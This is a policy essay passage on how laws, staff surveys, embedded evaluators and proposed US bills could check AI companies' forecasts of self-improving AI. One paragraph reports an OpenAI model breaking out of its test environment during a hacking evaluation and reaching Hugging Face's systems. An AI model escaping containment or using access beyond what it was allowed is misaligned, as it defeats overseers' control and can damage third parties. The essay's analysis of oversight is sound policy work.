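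Scoring forecasts is slow, however. A company that registered ten a quarter would need four and a half years to reach the roughly 180 needed to tell two similar groups apart, and many of its questions would concern the same few models. Registered forecasts are therefore more useful for catching a company that changes its story than for judging whether leaders or staff forecast better.

An internal prediction market would reward accuracy and update faster than a survey. But no law requires one, and it would face the same legal limits and conflicts of interest as the markets at Google and Microsoft.

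### Evaluators inside companies

An evaluator inside a company can see evidence that no survey collects. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic committed this autumn to hosting "embedded evaluators with employee-like access" and has begun working with them. According to Amodei, the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence* recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

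The federal government has also begun to press for outside checks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. No US statute yet requires companies to accept evaluators on their premises, and a company that has invited them can presumably ask them to leave.

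Evaluators are in the best position to compare leaders' and staff's forecasts. They could show both groups the same unreleased results, ask for probability forecasts the same afternoon, and report both sets of answers. If the gap between the groups closed, unequal information had probably caused it. If it remained, incentives or different ways of reasoning would be more likely explanations.

The weakness of placing evaluators inside an AI company is that they depend on that company. Anthropic, for example, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. An evaluator who spends months among a company's employees may also come to think as they do, which would make the evaluator's view less independent. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and for a law requiring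 every company to accept them.

### Whistleblower protection

Surveys and evaluators depend on the company's cooperation, and whistleblower laws are meant for cases where it refuses. In 2024 Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, write that OpenAI backed down because of press coverage and that the law offered little protection. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal.

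California has since passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. Its whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Companies may not punish these employees for warning of a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal way to report concerns. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traces the narrow coverage to late amendments. An engineer who trains models and thinks the company's forecast is badly wrong may therefore have no protection under the act.

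A 2019 EU directive protects workers, including contractors and former employees, who report breaches of EU law in many fields. The AI Act extends this protection to reports of breaches of its own rules, and under its timetable the extension took effect on 2 August 2026. The protection covers only reports of breaches, so a danger that breaks no rule may fall outside the law. Most of the people who build the leading American models also work in the United States.

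Federal proposals would go further. U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which went to committee that May, would protect AI workers who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to people's health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protection as an amendment to the annual defence bill, this time including contractors. The U.S. House's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from the same month, contains a third version.

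Sayidali and colleagues give an example of what the broader standard would change. During a test of its hacking skills, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that Grassley's bill could still fail to protect evaluators whom a company hires to test its models, and employees who report violations of state AI laws. The first gap would matter more if embedded evaluators became common.

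None of these laws and proposals is well suited to a disagreement about forecasts. If an employee expects the company to automate AI research by next summer and the chief executive says 2029, their disagreement is not a breach and is hardly a specific danger. It might count as a specific danger if the employee could also report that the company had no plan for controlling such a system.

An employee who thinks leaders are exaggerating would need a different law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects people at listed companies who report what they reasonably believe is fraud against shareholders. It has covered Anthropic's employees since the company's shares began trading in November. The employee would need grounds to think that the leaders did not believe their own forecast, because an honest difference of opinion about dates is not fraud.

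### Forecasts in share offerings

Under the US Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, a listed company is generally safe from private lawsuits over a forecast if it labels the forecast as such and adds meaningful warnings. It is also safe if the investors suing cannot prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. This "safe harbour" covers only statements about the future, so it would not cover a company's claim to investors that its present model can already do a researcher's job.

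The safe harbour also excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public. This exclusion covers Anthropic's amended filing of 10 November, in which the company wrote that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress because of what it expected from future models. It therefore made a forecast without the protection it would have had a few months later. Judges may still dismiss a suit over a forecast in an offering if the document carried specific warnings, but that defence comes from court decisions and is less certain than the safe harbour.

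The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets, can make exemptions from the 1995 act. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, has proposed a different kind of safe harbour, which would protect listed companies from suits for failing to report the impact of widely publicised events (Corso, 2026, *SEC's Atkins Floats Litigation 'Safe Harbor' For Public Cos*).

*Omnicare*, a 2015 Supreme Court case, offers the closest guidance on when a company must tell investors that its own people disagree. The court held that an opinion in an offering document can mislead if the company leaves out facts that undercut the basis investors would assume the opinion had. But the court added that investors should not expect every known fact to support the opinion. For example, it said a company could leave out one junior lawyer's doubt that a practice is legal when six senior colleagues approve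 it.

By the same reasoning, a company could probably forecast powerful AI by 2028 without mentioning one sceptical engineer. Silence would be much riskier if the company had surveyed its technical staff and found that nearly all of them thought the date wildly unrealistic, which gives companies a reason not to ask. This is one of the two main weaknesses of securities law as a source of information about staff opinion. The other is that the law protects investors, who can lose money on an exaggerated forecast but may profit from an understated danger.

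Other rules deal with safety statements directly. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. In September, senators proposed a measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements for some AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). Neither would easily catch a sentence like "not yet by a factor of 2", which was accurate but left out how close Anthropic thought it was.

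### The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals

Three proposals in Congress, none of which has become law, would give the government its own view of the most advanced models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The sponsors of SAFE AI released a discussion draft on 2 December, as Targeted News Service reported, and Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. The table draws on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

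| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer |
| Who would evaluate models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards, with tests before internal or public use |
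| Limits on the pace of progress | No | No | The regulator could set them |

SAFE AI would deal most directly with disputes inside companies. Its evaluators would test models before the company itself used them, which matters if a developer keeps its best model private. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds that companies would have to report incidents and could face civil penalties.

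The regulator could also require companies to limit "the rate of growth in capabilities". Amodei wants legislation to include speed limits too, to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. Enforcing such limits would require measuring the speed, and METR's estimates of how much Anthropic had accelerated ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on its assumptions. A company accused of exceeding a twofold limit could therefore find a credible method that put it below.

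Most of SAFE AI's measures would start 18 months after the bill passed, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once to halt a model. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the main rules would begin in July 2028. Clark puts the chance of AI that can build its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, and Greenblatt gives just under 30% for nearly the same milestone. Either figure is a reason to start well before anyone is sure, because most measures would still take 18 months to begin once forecasters agreed.

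Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR would in effect turn the Trump administration's current practice into law. Approval before release depends on what a finished model can do, so officials would need current assessments more than forecasts. But a dangerous model can cause harm inside a company before anyone applies to release it.

FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* called the July version a "visibility bill at heart". That version required companies with more than $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years to publish a safety framework and undergo an independent audit every year. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, as it has recently, it will grow eightfold between one audit and the next.

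A narrower bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have the government collect some of the evidence that forecasters lack. It would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that tests AI, to track how well AI systems can develop new ones. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents the bill as a response to a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, who asked the government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The joint statement shows that leaders and staff can want the same policy, but it doesn't include a probability or date from either group.

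### Giving staff forecasts formal weight

A regulator could also write staff surveys into its rules. For example, it might require extra testing whenever a company's technical staff estimate a greater than 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within a year.

The best argument for such a rule is that staff know things outsiders don't. They see a model fail at tasks missing from published benchmarks, and they notice when colleagues stop asking one another for help. A formal survey would also limit selective disclosure. In August Anthropic could choose whether to publish its central estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research. It would have had less freedom if an outside body had been about to publish the views of the company's researchers.

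Staff opinion already influences decisions through leaks, open letters and the small polls that Anthropic reports in its system cards. A properly sampled staff survey would give quiet employees the same weight as those who talk to reporters.

People answer differently once their answers have consequences. An employee with valuable shares may report a low probability to avoid triggering a rule that would delay a product, while a colleague who thinks the company is reckless may report a high one to trigger it. Scoring the forecasts later would do little to restrain either of them, because a small prize for accuracy is worth far less than a large shareholding, and someone who believes lives are at stake will care more about saving them than about a Brier score.

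A few such people could trigger the rule. Suppose 100 employees honestly believe the chance is 20%, and the rule applies when the average answer reaches 25%. If seven of them answer 100% instead, the average rises to 25.6%. Using the median would prevent this, because the middle answer would still be 20%. But a large group with the same financial interest could still shift the median, and shares give nearly everyone at a successful company that interest.

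Companies could also influence the result by choosing whom to survey. If safety researchers say 35% on average and product engineers say 10%, that choice can determine whether the rule is triggered. An outside body should therefore draw the sample from the full list of employees and publish the share who replied. It would have to withhold results for very small teams, or managers could work out who said what.

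Whatever the sampling method, a company could still tell its staff less. If a rule were more likely to apply when many employees knew about an unreleased model, leaders would have a reason to share test results with only a few trusted people. The survey would then measure the opinions of employees who knew little, and safety work might suffer because fewer people could spot a problem. At a listed company, the survey result could also move the share price, so the outside body would need to control its release as carefully as the company controls the release of its earnings.

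Leaders can also object that giving staff forecasts more weight is unfair, because leaders are legally responsible for the company's decisions, while an employee loses nothing by giving a wrong forecast in an anonymous survey. Staff are also not reliably better forecasters, especially of when their own projects will finish.

These objections are much weaker if a high answer leads only to a closer look. A rule could say that when staff and leaders differ by more than a set amount, embedded evaluators get access to the relevant tests and ask both groups for their reasons. Employees would have little to gain by exaggerating, because the evaluators would soon see the evidence, and the review would take some of the company's time but would not stop a product launch. The survey should also ask for things that evaluators can check, such as the hardest task an employee has seen the newest model complete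 alone and the last one it failed.
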